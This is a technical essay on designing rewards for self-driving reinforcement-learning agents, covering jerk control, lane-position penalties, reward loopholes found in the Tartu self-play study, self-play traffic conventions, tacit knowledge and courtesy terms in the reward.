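Designers can also have the agent choose a steering rate instead of an angle, so that the wheels can no longer jump from one side to the other in a single step. Similarly, if the agent chooses jerk instead of acceleration, the acceleration cannot jump.

Gigaflow's agents control the car by choosing its jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. At each step they choose one of four values for speeding up or braking (−15, −4, 0 or 4 m/s³) and one of three for lateral motion (−4, 0 or 4 m/s³), which makes 12 possible actions. The simulator adds the resulting change to the current acceleration, keeps the total within set limits and works out the steering angle needed. It also limits steering to 0.6 radians (about 34 degrees) per second. At the standard setting, the swing in lateral acceleration from 2.8 m/s² one way to 2.8 m/s² the other would take at least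 1.4 seconds instead of 0.1.

With so few actions, an agent could have trouble driving straight. Each lateral command changes the lateral acceleration by 1.2 m/s² over a 0.3-second training step. A car leaving a bend at the limit of 4 m/s² would pass through 2.8, 1.6 and 0.4 and then reach −0.8. It would never reach zero, so it would have to keep steering left and right. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues solved this by setting the acceleration to zero whenever it would change sign. They found that this made it easier for agents to wait in place or hold a constant speed and produced smoother trajectories.

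Jerk control is harder to learn because the same command has different effects depending on the car's current acceleration. Rothenhäusler and colleagues compared it with direct control of acceleration and steering rate, with and without comfort limits. The "aggressive" limits come from the extremes of human driving, and the tighter "normal" limits are based on what seated passengers find comfortable.

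| What the agent controls | Comfort limits | Reached goal | Collided | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceleration and steering rate | None | 98.7% | 0.48% | 0.25% |
| Jerk | None | 97.7% | 1.16% | 0.53% |
| Jerk | Aggressive | 96.4% | 1.79% | 1.00% |
| Acceleration and steering rate | Aggressive | 96.9% | 1.65% | 0.71% |
| Acceleration and steering rate | Normal | 92.7% | 2.27% | 1.15% |

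In the last two rows, the simulator calculates at every step which commands stay within the limits and spreads the agent's 91 choices across that range. A simpler version replaces any forbidden command with the nearest permitted one, so at high speed many choices lead to the same steering. It still did almost as well under the aggressive limits, with collisions in 1.68% of cases, and slightly better under the normal limits, with collisions in 2.12%.

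The limits removed almost all comfort violations, but they did not make the driving gentle. Agents under aggressive limits spent about 74% of their time steps in the range between normal and aggressive acceleration or braking. The reward therefore still has to encourage smooth driving within the limits.

Rothenhäusler and colleagues describe the drawbacks of the limits as small, but even the aggressive limits more than tripled the collision rate. The agent without limits may have avoided some of the additional crashes only by moving in ways no real car could. But the comfort limits are well within what a car can physically do, so a harsh but possible swerve might have prevented others. The experiment cannot distinguish between these two kinds of crash.

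### When smoothing delays a swerve

A limit on jerk can cause a crash. Suppose a car travelling at 15 m/s must move 2 metres sideways to miss an obstacle, and its lateral acceleration can reach 4 m/s². The table ignores the time needed to straighten up afterwards.

| Limit on lateral jerk | Time to move 2 m | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 s | 15 m |
| 15 m/s³, the highest in the experiment by de Winkel and colleagues | 1.1 s | 17 m |
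| 4 m/s³, as in Gigaflow | 1.5 s | 22 m |
| 0.6 m/s³, Förstberg's threshold | 2.7 s | 41 m |

A threshold taken from train passengers would make the swerve useless in most emergencies. Gigaflow's limit adds 7 metres, but its agents can brake much more abruptly than they can swerve. At −15 m/s³, a car goes from constant speed to full braking in a third of a second.

Holding each command for several steps has a similar drawback. In *Implicit Action Chunking for Smooth Continuous Control*, Liang, Pei and colleagues (2026) train an agent to choose a command and keep it for three steps. The critic learns from the total reward over those steps, and a CAPS-like penalty discourages large changes between successive choices. If each step lasted 0.1 seconds, the agent could take up to 0.2 seconds longer to respond to a hazard that appeared just after a choice, and a car moving at 15 m/s would travel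 3 metres in that time.

The method nevertheless made driving both safer and smoother in two CARLA tests. When overtaking two slow cars on a narrow road, its agent succeeded every time, while the best rival smoothing method succeeded in 20% of attempts and had far more steering jitter. In emergency braking for a pedestrian, every method avoided a collision, but this one roughly halved the jerk and kept a slightly larger safety margin. On a simulated reaching task, longer holding helped only up to a point. Average reward rose from 784 with no holding to 923 with three steps, then fell to 845 with five. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed holding time may limit the agent's response to abrupt changes.

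### Corrections that people leave out

Researchers often describe human steering as intermittent: the driver holds the wheel nearly still, lets the car drift a little, and then makes one short correction. Drivers also leave the lane centre on purpose. Peng, Wei and colleagues tested a controller trained on recordings of ten drivers who cut curves, but it mostly stayed near the lane centre. It also planned only one second ahead, which may have made it feel jerky.

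Many controllers penalise the square of the lane error, which partly captures human tolerance of small errors. The penalty for a 5 cm error is a hundredth of that for a 50 cm error, whereas it would be a tenth if the penalty were proportional to the error. But the penalty is zero only at the exact centre. If the reward also penalises the square of each steering adjustment, and the car responds roughly in proportion to its steering, the best policy corrects in proportion to the error, so it continually makes tiny corrections to tiny errors.

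A tolerance band is closer to how humans drive. With a penalty of max(0, |e| − d)², where e is the lane error and d the tolerance, the agent gains nothing by correcting an error smaller than d. *CaRL* similarly allowed half a metre of movement without penalty in nuPlan.

The band removes the reason for small corrections, but it does not make the agent combine its corrections into one. A squared penalty on steering changes encourages the agent to split them up. Turning the wheels by 2 degrees at once gives a penalty of 2² = 4, while ten changes of 0.2 degrees give a total of only 0.4. To favour one deliberate movement, the reward would need a fixed penalty for each correction, whatever its size. Such a penalty is harder to learn from, because making an unnecessary correction smaller does not reduce the penalty until the agent omits the correction altogether.

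## Driving at the lane edge and other exploited gaps in the reward

A tolerance band removes the reason for tiny steering corrections, but it rewards every position inside the band equally, so other parts of the reward determine where in the lane the car drives. In bends, these tend to favour the inside edge, where the path is shorter. In a 3.5-metre lane, a car 1.9 metres wide can move 0.8 metres inwards from the centre. This shortens its path through a 90-degree bend by 0.8 × π/2, or about 1.3 metres, whatever the bend's radius.

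The agent gains from cutting a corner only if a shorter drive earns more reward. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, publishes example rewards for DeepRacer, a model race car for teaching reinforcement learning. One of them gives 1 point for each step the car spends between the track's borders. A slow lap contains more steps, so this reward alone gives the agent no reason to cut a corner. A discounted reward for arriving does give it a reason, and so does a reward for progress along the lane centre, because a car on the inside of a bend passes more of the centre line for each metre it drives.

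Another AWS example gives the car 1 point when it is within a tenth of the track's width of the centre line, 0.5 points within a quarter and 0.1 points within a half. Such a reward discourages corner cutting, but if it is too high at the centre, the car stays there when it should not. The racing agent in the audit by Knox and colleagues stayed close to the track centre, and a road car with a similar reward may not move over for a cyclist.

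A designer can also penalise driving near the edge. In *Risk-Aware Reward Shaping of Reinforcement Learning Agents for Autonomous Driving*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) raised the penalty for risky positions in a simple racing simulator from 1 point to 200. Over 1,000 test drives, their PPO agent drove near the edge 3,177 times, down from 5,323, and left the track 5 times, down from 721. However, they had also increased the reward for exploring and lengthened the training drives, and agents trained with two other algorithms barely changed.

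### Where people drive in their lanes

Human drivers cut bends too, but by much less than 0.8 metres. For *Self-Perception Versus Objective Driving Behavior* (2024), 62 people drove the same route near Kempten in Germany, with 49 bends on rural roads. On average they moved towards the inside of a bend by a little under 0.1 metres for each 1 m/s² of sideways acceleration, or nearly 0.2 metres at 2 m/s². They also drove 0.15 metres right of the lane centre in bends, compared with 0.04 metres on straight roads. One explanation is that drivers correct a drift towards oncoming traffic sooner than a drift towards the verge.

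Igneczi, Horvath and colleagues recorded 15 drivers on a Hungarian main road for *Curve Trajectory Model for Human Preferred Path Planning of Automated Vehicles* (2023). For several of them, the distance from the lane centre grew roughly in proportion to the sharpness of the bend. Some of the Kempten drivers drifted outwards instead of cutting corners, and in *Act Natural! Projecting Autonomous System Trajectories Into Naturalistic Behavior Sets* (2024), 39 recorded trajectories through one curved lane kept to its outside.

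Drivers also adjust their lane position in response to other vehicles. Older measurements on American highways show that passenger cars moved about 0.3 metres to the right when they met a truck or bus, but the average car still stayed nearly 0.6 metres from the edge of the pavement.

Kolekar, de Winter and Abbink (2020), in *Human-like driving behaviour emerges from a risk-based driver model*, reproduced several such habits with a single rule. Their simulated driver slows down or steers only when the perceived risk exceeds a threshold, rather than aiming for a best position. Like the people in published studies, it cuts tight bends more than gentle ones and moves away from parked cars. A reward with one preferred position for the whole drive cannot describe this behaviour, because the driver's position depends on the bend and the surroundings.

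### The Tartu study

*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, which researchers at the University of Tartu published in August 2026, examines in detail how self-play agents exploit gaps in a reward or fail because of them. The researchers wanted a system like Gigaflow that could eventually drive a real car in Tartu. They trained on a detailed map of the city with 436 km of lanes, from small residential streets to junctions with 16 incoming lanes.

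Each training drive lasts 20 to 40 seconds, in steps of 0.1 seconds, and has 32 agents in a square 200 metres wide, along with parked vehicles and pedestrians who follow fixed paths. Each agent has up to eight waypoints, about five seconds apart at the speed limit. As in Gigaflow, each agent receives its own random reward weights as an input.

| Term | Reward or penalty | Range of the weight |
|---|---|---|
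| Waypoint | +0.25 for coming within 1 to 3 m | Fixed |
| Collision | The weight × (1 + 0.1 per m/s of speed) | 0 to 1 |
| Hitting the road border | The same formula | 0 to 1 |
| Red light | The weight, for crossing the stop line | 0 to 1 |
| Comfort | The weight, per step with acceleration above 3 m/s² | 0 to 0.01 |
| Lane centre | Depends on distance from a preferred position, per step | 0.000025 to 0.0025; position up to 0.3 m either side of the centre |
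| Lane direction | Mainly a penalty for facing the wrong way, per step | 0.000025 to 0.025 |
| Moving forward | Up to 0.00025 per step at 2.5 m/s or more | Fixed |

A collision also ends the agent's drive if its collision weight is at least 0.5, and the same applies to the road border.

The researchers trained two networks with about 600,000 parameters each, a tenth as many as Gigaflow's. The first, Deep Sets, condenses each group of observed objects into a summary and has a memory of earlier steps. The second, a Transformer, relates all the observed objects to one another but receives only data from the current moment. Each trained for eight to ten days on one GPU. In that time Deep Sets gathered 630 years of driving experience and the Transformer 57, compared with Gigaflow's 9,500.

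For the tests, the researchers set every reward weight to its maximum and the preferred lane position to the centre. The table gives driving scores for the three sets of CARLA routes and, for Waymax, the combined score that Gigaflow's developers devised.

| Benchmark | Deep Sets | Transformer | Gigaflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, Leaderboard 1.0 test routes | 30 | 29 | 93 |
| CARLA, LAV routes | 27 | 17 | 99 |
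| CARLA, Longest6 routes | 18 | 23 | 92 |
| Waymax | 93.6 | 96.4 | 99.2 |

Differences other than the reward could also help explain the gap. Gigaflow had a larger network, trained for longer, and used altered versions of CARLA's maps in training, while the Tartu policies had never encountered those maps. The Tartu policies sometimes stopped halfway through a tight turn that they had room to complete. They also left the route in 45% of the CARLA scenarios, often when stopped vehicles blocked the way to a waypoint.

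The Transformer completed between 67% and 84% of the route distance on the three benchmarks, but penalties for infractions then cut its score by more than half. Few of these penalties were for collisions. Across all three benchmarks, it had 15 collisions with vehicles and one with a pedestrian, which the researchers consider broadly similar to Gigaflow's record.

### Failures at the road edge

In Waymax, the Transformer crashed or left the road in about 3.7% of scenes, compared with 0.8% for Gigaflow. The researchers examined 56 failures of their policies there:

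| Cause | Share |
|---|---|
| A vehicle appears in front of or inside the car | 20% |
| The car drives too close to the road edge and hits it | 18% |
| The car turns away from a nearby edge too sharply and its rear end hits it | 14% |
| The car hits a vehicle that brakes ahead or comes from the side | 14% |
| The car leaves too little room when passing | 13% |
| The car enters another vehicle's lane and that vehicle hits it | 11% |
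| Other | 10% |

The two kinds of edge failure probably have the same cause. When a car steers away from an edge, the bodywork behind its rear axle swings towards that edge. On a car with a 2.8-metre wheelbase and one metre of bodywork behind the axle, the rear swings out about 11 cm at 38 degrees of steering, the sharpest angle in the Tartu simulator. The car can therefore hit the edge this way only if it was already very close.

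Nothing in the reward directly discourages driving that close. A car 2 cm from the border loses nothing for it until they touch, except through the lane-centre term:

r = C × (−x + 0.05e^(0.5 − x)),

where C is the weight and x the distance in metres from the preferred position. The part in brackets is +0.082 at the preferred position and −0.970 one metre away. It changes sign at about 8 cm, so the term is a small bonus near the centre and a penalty everywhere else. Five seconds, the usual time between waypoints, contain 50 steps:

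| Five seconds of driving | Smallest weight (0.000025) | Largest weight (0.0025) |
|---|---|---|
| On the lane centre | +0.0001 | +0.010 |
| 1 m from the centre | −0.0012 | −0.121 |
| Difference | 0.0013 | 0.132 |
| Difference as a share of one waypoint (0.25) | 0.5% | 53% |

When the weight is smallest, lane position barely affects the agent's reward, so cutting a bend is worthwhile for almost any gain in time. At the largest weight, driving a metre off centre for five seconds incurs a penalty of more than half the reward for reaching a waypoint. Gigaflow uses nearly the same formula, but its penalty for the same five seconds is at most 4% of the waypoint reward.

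The largest weight can also discourage a car from giving a cyclist room. At 10 m/s, the maximum collision penalty is 2 points. Counting only that penalty, moving over by a metre for five seconds is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk of a crash by more than 6.6 percentage points, compared with 0.07 percentage points for the smallest weight. A crash also ends the drive and the chance of reaching further waypoints, so the actual threshold for the largest weight is lower, but it would still be far too high for a real road.

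The tests used the largest lane-centre weight, which may have contributed to the 13% of failures in which the car left too little room when passing. Yet the same weight did not keep other cars away from the road edge. Repeating the Waymax test with several lane-centre weights would show whether a lower weight reduces passing failures but increases driving at the road edge.

### What the reward weights changed

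Raising the border penalty would probably not help either. In the last tenth of the Transformer's training, agents with very low border weights hit the border more often, but above a weight of 0.25 there was no further effect. Even the rule that ends the drive at weights of 0.5 or more made no visible difference. The researchers suggest that an agent gains so little by hitting the border that a modest penalty is enough to deter it. The remaining accidents would then be errors of control or judgement, which a larger penalty does not correct.

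The risk of a collision depends on both drivers. Pairs in which both agents had a collision weight below 0.1 made up 1% of all pairs but 8% of collisions. At least one agent had a weight that low in 49% of collisions, compared with the roughly 19% that would be expected in random pairs. If one driver was careless, the other's weight made little difference, so the safety of a passenger in a careful car still depends on the surrounding traffic.

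Agents drove close to the preferred lane position they were given, except near the maximum offset of 0.3 metres to the right, where the road edge probably left too little room.

### Red lights and stop signs

The Transformer committed many red-light violations in CARLA. The researchers inspected 110 of them and estimate that 84% arose because CARLA and the Tartu simulator define a violation differently. The Tartu simulator penalises a car that touches a stop line while the light is red. CARLA also penalises a car that has already crossed the line but has not fully entered the junction when the light changes. The Transformer was trained on the Tartu rule and had not broken it in these cases, so training with CARLA's definition should remove most such violations.

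The other 16%, about 18 cases, came from a loophole in the reward. The simulator represents a traffic light as a coloured stop line across the lane that enters the junction. The line does not extend across the oncoming lane, so a car can use that lane to drive round the line and enter the junction on red without a penalty. Gigaflow's reward seems to have the same gap, but its agents ran almost no red lights in CARLA. The Tartu researchers could not explain the difference.

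The reward had no term for stop signs because the Tartu map does not distinguish them from yield signs. Yield signs are much more common in the city, so the researchers treated every stop or yield line as a yield line and gave no penalty for crossing it. In 62% of 117 stop-sign violations in CARLA, the car had no one to give way to. In 24%, it stopped for another vehicle, but before or after the required place. The remaining 14% were dangerous because the car failed to stop when it needed to.

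To find out what the policy had learned about giving way, the researchers staged 63 encounters on the Tartu map between a car on a main road and one on a side road with a stop line. The cars would have collided if both had kept their speed. There were no collisions, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of encounters, when the car at the stop line should have. Hiding the stop lines from the agents changed who gave way in only one encounter. The policy had learned to avoid collisions with copies of itself without using stop lines to decide who goes first.

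The car treated pedestrians just as inconsistently. It stopped in 39% of the 64 scenes where a pedestrian was waiting at a crosswalk. When the pedestrian was already walking across, the car stopped in 14% of scenes, passed behind the pedestrian in 71% and drove across in front in 15%. The reward penalises none of this unless the car and pedestrian collide. The agents also receive no label that distinguishes pedestrians from vehicles, although they can infer the difference from size and speed.

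The car learned to follow some traffic rules without a reward term for them. In 128 scenes where it had to turn but started in the wrong lane, it changed lanes before turning in all but one. For left turns, however, it often changed lanes only one to three seconds beforehand. The results of these tests probably differ because turning from the wrong lane risks a collision or a missed waypoint, whereas ignoring a stop line brings no penalty if the other car gives way.

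### Impatience at red lights

A correctly drawn stop line can still fail to stop a car, because discounting makes waiting costly. If the rewards beyond a light are worth V points now, waiting T seconds reduces them by

V × (1 − γ^(T/Δt)),

where γ is the discount factor and Δt the length of a step. Once this loss exceeds the red-light penalty, the agent does better to drive through. The table shows the longest wait that is still worthwhile if V is 4 points, the most that a Gigaflow agent's goals can be worth. Because those goals lie some distance beyond the light, a real agent should be somewhat more patient.

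| Penalty for running the light | γ = 0.999, 0.3 s steps (Gigaflow) | γ = 0.99, 0.1 s steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7.6 s | 0.3 s |
| 0.5 | 40 s | 1.3 s |
| 1 | 86 s | 2.9 s |

The second column of waiting times uses the discount factor from the first section's examples. With that factor, even the largest penalty would not keep the car waiting for three seconds.

This is why red lights in Gigaflow's training lasted at most ten seconds, as they also do in the Tartu simulator. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also turned off a small time penalty whenever a car was stationary, which made agents more likely to wait.

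The cap may work less well for networks with memory. Gigaflow's agents still waited at longer lights, but they have no memory of how long they have been standing. A network with memory could in principle learn that a light always changes within ten seconds and behave differently when one does not. Ending the drive at a red-light violation, as *CaRL* does, is a more direct remedy.

### Does patching the gaps converge?

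Each of these gaps has an obvious fix, but the fixes have side effects. The Tartu researchers propose adding a penalty for driving through a junction while the light is red, which would make the detour through the oncoming lane pointless. But the simulator would have to record when each car entered the junction. Otherwise the penalty would also apply to a car that entered on green and was still clearing the junction, and would encourage it to stop in the middle.

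Penalising the detour itself is another option. Delavari and colleagues list penalties for entering oncoming lanes among the terms in use, and the Tartu reward already has a similar lane-direction term. If the simulator judges direction by the oncoming lane, a car with the largest weight loses 0.25 points for each second there. It therefore loses 0.5 points for a two-second detour, compared with 1 for crossing the red line. Doubling the weight would remove that advantage but also double the penalty for passing a broken-down van.

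Gigaflow is the best evidence that patching can converge. Its developers repeatedly trained policies, watched videos of the remaining collisions and departures from the road, and fixed those that came from programming errors. In the end, most departures from the road involved false gaps between lanes in the map files, some less than a millimetre wide. After these repairs, the simulated cars averaged more than 3 million km between incidents.

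However, that process could find only events that the simulator recorded. A car that drives round a stop line leaves no record of a violation, so watching every recorded violation would never reveal it. The Tartu researchers found the loophole because CARLA applied a different rule. This mismatch produced most of the violations, but it also exposed the loophole, so testing a policy under several independent definitions of each offence seems a better way to find gaps than refining one definition.

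New traffic can also expose faults that training did not. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, a policy trained in self-play with a simple reward drove through 1,000 busy scenes. It scored 59 out of 100 when policies trained the same way controlled the other vehicles, 45 when a rule-based model did, and 37 when the vehicles replayed recorded human driving. Replayed vehicles are harder for any planner because they cannot react, but a rule-based planner lost 29% of its score between the first and last settings, while the self-play policy lost 38%. A reward patched until it works well in self-play may need more patches when the other drivers are people.

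None of these studies counted how many new loopholes appeared after each repair, so it is unknown whether the number falls towards zero. Some gaps are also hard to patch because no one can write the missing term. A penalty for failing to give way requires a program that can tell whether a car gave way, but a car that slows down may be yielding or slowing for the bend ahead. The Tartu researchers have not found a general method for detecting yielding at a stop line.

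## What drivers know but cannot state

Drivers can usually tell whether an approaching car is giving way, even if they could not explain how. Philosophers use the term tacit knowledge for knowledge that people use but cannot fully put into words. If good driving depends on it, a designer who writes the reward by hand may leave out part of what good driving requires, even after patching many gaps.

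### Polanyi's cyclist

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, made the idea famous with the example of riding a bicycle. In *Tacit Knowing* (1962), he observes that people can ride without being able to tell how they keep their balance, and may even have a wrong idea of how they do it. In *The Logic of Tacit Inference* (1966), he gives a formula for what the rider has to do. When the bicycle leans by an angle α at speed v, the rider must steer towards that side along a curve with radius

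r ∝ v² / α.

At 5 m/s, a rider leaning 5 degrees needs to turn with a radius of about 29 metres, and a rider leaning 10 degrees needs a radius of about 14 metres. Memorising this relationship does not help a beginner, who cannot work out the radius before falling over.

Polanyi argues that someone who had learned a driving manual by heart but had never seen a car would still have to discover at the wheel what each instruction meant in practice. With experience, the driver thinks less about the text and relies on the skill. Being able to teach driving does not prove that the teacher can put the whole skill into words, because the pupil has to work out whatever the instructions leave out.

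Gourlay (2005), in *Tacit knowledge*, replies that cyclists do not follow Polanyi's formula at all. Tyre marks on dry ground show that the front wheel briefly turns away from a turn before turning into it, although most riders believe they steer towards it from the start. Gourlay's verdict that Polanyi was "completely wrong" seems too strong, because this evidence concerns the start of a turn and the formula still describes a steady one. But if riders misdescribe their own steering, expert drivers may also give a designer rules that they do not follow. A reward term built on such a rule would train the agent to follow the rule instead of driving as the experts do.

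Gourlay also doubts that skilled movement always depends on stored knowledge, because some researchers explain it by the physical properties of the body and its surroundings. Reward design does not depend on settling this dispute, because the designer cannot get a rule by asking the cyclist, whether or not the cyclist has a hidden one.

### Balancing and negotiating traffic

The sociologist Harry Collins argues that Polanyi's bicycle example mixes the bodily skill of staying upright with the understanding of other people that riding through traffic also requires. *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (Collins, 2010) distinguishes three kinds of tacit knowledge by what prevents people from stating it. The driving examples in the table are illustrations.

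| Kind | Why people do not state it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Relational | No one has needed to, or taken the trouble | A taxi driver knows which hedge hides a cycle path |
| Somatic | It depends on how the body and brain work | A driver presses the brake just hard enough |
| Collective | It belongs to a community and changes with it | A driver knows when another car's pause is an offer |

A designer can obtain relational knowledge by asking enough people. Collins expects that science will eventually explain somatic knowledge and that machines will reproduce much of it. Collective knowledge is the only kind that seems to him impossible to describe in writing.

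Collins's main illustration is traffic. A cyclist at a busy junction has to make eye contact with drivers in a way that gets the cyclist through safely without provoking an unwanted response, and the right way differs between Amsterdam, Delhi and New York. On a visit to China in 2005, Collins saw vehicles turn left by moving into the far lane of the opposing carriageway, while oncoming drivers judged what they intended and made room. In Italy, he found that drivers expected surprises and shared responsibility for dealing with them, whereas British and American drivers got angry when others broke the rules. These are one traveller's impressions, and Collins notes that Chinese driving may have changed since.

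Rules cannot easily replace this knowledge, because each rule needs another to explain how to apply it. "Do not walk too close to others in the street" is useful only to someone who knows what counts as too close by day, at night, in a crowd or on an empty pavement. According to Collins, even a list of every past case would go out of date, and someone who understood the society would have to keep updating it.

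Collins went further in a magazine article quoted in Knowledge Problem's *New Work on Tacit Knowledge*, calling traffic conventions "unknowable to any entity but humans". That claim is now outdated. Driverless taxis carry passengers through busy cities, and language models handle changing context and misspelt text, which Collins thought machines could not do. However, language models learned to do this from vast amounts of human writing, and no one gave them a complete set of rules, so their success is compatible with the narrower claim that people cannot write such knowledge down.

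The philosopher Stephen Turner accepts that tacit knowledge is social but denies, in *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge*, that a collective possesses it. On either view, newcomers acquire it by dealing with other people.

### The argument against hand-written rewards

These ideas suggest a short argument:

1. Good driving depends partly on knowledge that drivers use but cannot state.
2. A hand-written reward contains only what its author can state.
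3. Therefore, a hand-written reward omits part of good driving.

The first premise is weaker than it looks, because some of what drivers leave unsaid is relational, and patient interviews or measurements could reveal it. For instance, engineers have measured how far people move over in bends, although few drivers could give the figure. The second premise is true almost by definition. A designer can capture more by asking people to rate drives and using the ratings as scores, but the reward is then no longer fully hand-written.

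Even if both premises are true, the conclusion applies only to the reward. The trained agent may still acquire the missing knowledge, because an agent can learn things that its reward does not specify. This is why Knox and colleagues advise measuring outcomes instead of methods. A designer who cannot explain how to balance can still penalise falling over, and the agent can learn to balance from that penalty.

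Machines can learn bodily skills by trial and error, even when people cannot put those skills into words. The simulated cyclist of 1998 learned to balance this way, though it rode in pointless circles. Gigaflow's agents learned to steer, brake and merge without any recordings of human drivers. Collins suggested that a robot with fast enough reactions might ride a bicycle by following Polanyi's formula, which would make that part of cycling less tacit. The philosopher Tim Thornton objects in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* that a robot's abilities cannot change what a human rider knows, and that Collins has confused the knowledge with the task. This distinction helps the designer, who needs a car that can perform the task, whether or not it does so as a person would.

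Whether a convention for giving way works depends on how other drivers respond to it, and several incompatible conventions can all prevent collisions. Balancing a bicycle is different because gravity acts the same way everywhere, so any method that keeps the bicycle upright is good enough.

### Two cars at a junction

Suppose two cars on perpendicular roads reach an unmarked junction at the same moment. Each can go or wait. In each cell, the first number is the left-hand car's payoff and the second is the right-hand car's. The numbers are invented.

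| | Right-hand car goes | Right-hand car waits |
|---|---|---|
| Left-hand car goes | −20, −20 | 2, 1 |
| Left-hand car waits | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |

Each car loses 20 points in a crash. If one car goes and the other waits, the car that goes earns 2 points and the car that waits, which crosses a little later, earns 1. If both wait, neither earns anything.

Game theorists call an outcome an equilibrium if neither side can do better by changing its own choice alone. This game has two equilibria in which the cars make definite choices, one where the right-hand car goes first and one where the left-hand car does. Drivers who all follow the same convention never crash, and they average 1.5 points if they arrive from each side equally often. The payoffs give no reason to prefer one convention to the other.

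In self-play, a small chance difference early in training can decide which car learns to go first. A car does better by going than by waiting only if the other car goes in less than 2/23 of encounters (about 8.7%). Suppose the left-hand car starts out going in 20% of encounters and the right-hand car in 5%. The left-hand car then earns 0.9 on average by going and 0.05 by waiting, so it learns to go more often. The right-hand car earns −2.4 by going and 0.2 by waiting, so it learns to wait. The difference grows until the left-hand car always goes first.

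If this agent drives among people who let the right-hand car go first, both cars wait when it arrives on the right, and both go when it arrives on the left. Its average score falls from 1.5 points to −10, although its reward function and skill haven't changed. On a real road, one of the drivers would usually brake in time, and many of the crashes would become standoffs.

A designer who knows the local rule can include it in the reward. With a 3-point penalty for going ahead of a car on the right, the left-hand car scores −1 if it goes while the other waits and 0 if it waits, so the wrong convention is no longer stable. This works for rules as clear as priority to the right. Writing such a penalty is much harder when two drivers meet in a street narrowed by parked cars, or when the driver with priority hangs back to let the other through.

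*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* describes driving as a game in which each driver has personal goals but must coordinate with others. Agents trained by self-play in Hanabi, a cooperative card game, and Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, have developed private conventions and then played poorly with people. On the road, an agent rewarded only for arriving safely might learn to drive in reverse or on the wrong side.

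The paper's experiments also support this. Agents trained by plain self-play collided in 1.0% of test scenes when copies of themselves drove the other vehicles, and in 2.7% when those vehicles replayed recorded human driving. Some of the extra collisions were unavoidable, but the agents were at fault in 2.1% of the replayed scenes.

In staged encounters, the Tartu agents avoided collisions even though the car on the main road often gave way, so they had evidently settled on a convention of their own. When the researchers tested them in CARLA, where a different program controls the other cars, the agents became blocked in 17% of scenarios. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* describes two typical cases. In one, the agent moved out to pass a vehicle and met another coming towards it. Both braked in time, but then neither moved. Two of the Transformer's 15 collisions with vehicles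 occurred because it failed to yield at a four-way stop.

In the junction game, if the other cars in training always let the right-hand car go first, the agent can learn to do the same from the original payoffs, with no term for priority. The other drivers' behaviour supplies the missing information. A designer who cannot write a convention into the reward will have similar trouble programming simulated drivers to follow it, but recordings of real drivers contain it.

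### Self-driving cars among people

*The Halting Problem* (2023), by Barry Brown, Mathias Broth and Erik Vinkhuyzen, examines how self-driving cars cope with human drivers. According to the University of Copenhagen (2023), the researchers analysed 18 hours of footage from 70 YouTube videos, studying individual sequences in depth. The videos showed Waymo's driverless cars and Teslas using Full Self-Driving. Both sometimes failed to yield to other road users, and sometimes failed to go when others had yielded to them.

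The second fault, ignoring another driver's offer to go first, is easy to miss in a simulator because it causes no collision and delays the car by only a few seconds. But the other driver has to decide whether to keep waiting or go, and if both start moving at once, they have to stop again.

People who post such videos may choose the most striking moments, so the study can show how encounters go wrong but not how often. The systems have also changed a great deal since 2023.

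*Designing Motion* (Brown, Laurier and Vinkhuyzen, 2023) uses video from five countries to identify five elements of movement that road users interpret: gaps, speed, position, indicating and stopping. *Driverless cars can cause chaos on roads* (Brown, 2024) explains that people combine these elements to make and accept offers, make requests, and show urgency and preferences. The original version of that article, *Driverless cars* in The Conversation, describes a tendency of self-driving cars to stop in the middle of the road whenever they encounter a perceived problem. This can confuse or endanger the people behind, even though stopping feels safe to a designer.

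In Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* (2026), Brown observes that drivers show their intentions by varying their speed, and that computers still struggle with this kind of interaction.

An ordinary reward might not teach a car to show a pedestrian that it will stop. Suppose a car travelling at 10 m/s is 50 metres from a crossing where a pedestrian is waiting. It can brake at 1 m/s² immediately and stop at the line after ten seconds. Or it can keep its speed for three seconds, brake at 2.5 m/s² and stop at the same line after seven. Neither option causes a collision or exceeds Gigaflow's limit of 3 m/s² for comfortable acceleration, and a reward for early progress favours the second. But for the first three seconds of the second option, the pedestrian cannot tell whether the car will stop, and a human driver might brake early for that reason.

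Waymo reported that its cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark traffic lights in one day during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. Waymo designs the cars to treat such a junction as a four-way stop, where drivers work out the order among themselves, but the cars sometimes request confirmation from a remote team first. So many requests arrived at once that the replies came late, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. The immediate cause was the queue of requests, so the incident does not prove that the cars misread other drivers. It does show that hesitation with little effect at one junction can add up across a city.

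### Courtesy as a reward term

Several researchers have tried to include consideration for others in the reward. In *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (2016), Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues observed that a car's movements change what people do. They fitted a reward function to human driving, used it to predict how a person would respond to each possible manoeuvre, and had the car choose a manoeuvre taking those predicted responses into account.

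The car found several ways to influence people. It merged in front of a driver to make the driver slow down, and at a junction it backed up slightly so that the other driver would go first, although no one had programmed reversing as a signal. In a user study, people responded broadly as the car had planned. This supports the view that agents can discover social skills from outcomes, provided they have a good model of the people around them. Here, that model came from human driving rather than from a designer's description of it. The method also takes no account of whether the person benefits.

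Liting Sun and colleagues addressed this in *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018). They added a term for the inconvenience that the car causes:

total cost = own cost + λ × (other driver's cost − other driver's cost in the alternative),

where λ sets how much courtesy counts. The alternative can be what the other driver could have done if the car had not been there, if it had carried on as before, or if it had tried only to help. Suppose a tight merge costs the car 1 point and the driver behind it 4, while a wider one costs them 2.5 and 0.5. A selfish car merges tightly, but any λ above about 0.43 makes the wider merge better. In simulation, courteous cars did leave more space when merging in front of a person. The term also helped to explain how people drove in NGSIM, a set of recordings of American traffic.

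*Social Behavior for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), by Wilko Schwarting and colleagues, uses a measure from psychology called social value orientation. Each driver maximises

cos φ × own reward + sin φ × other driver's reward.

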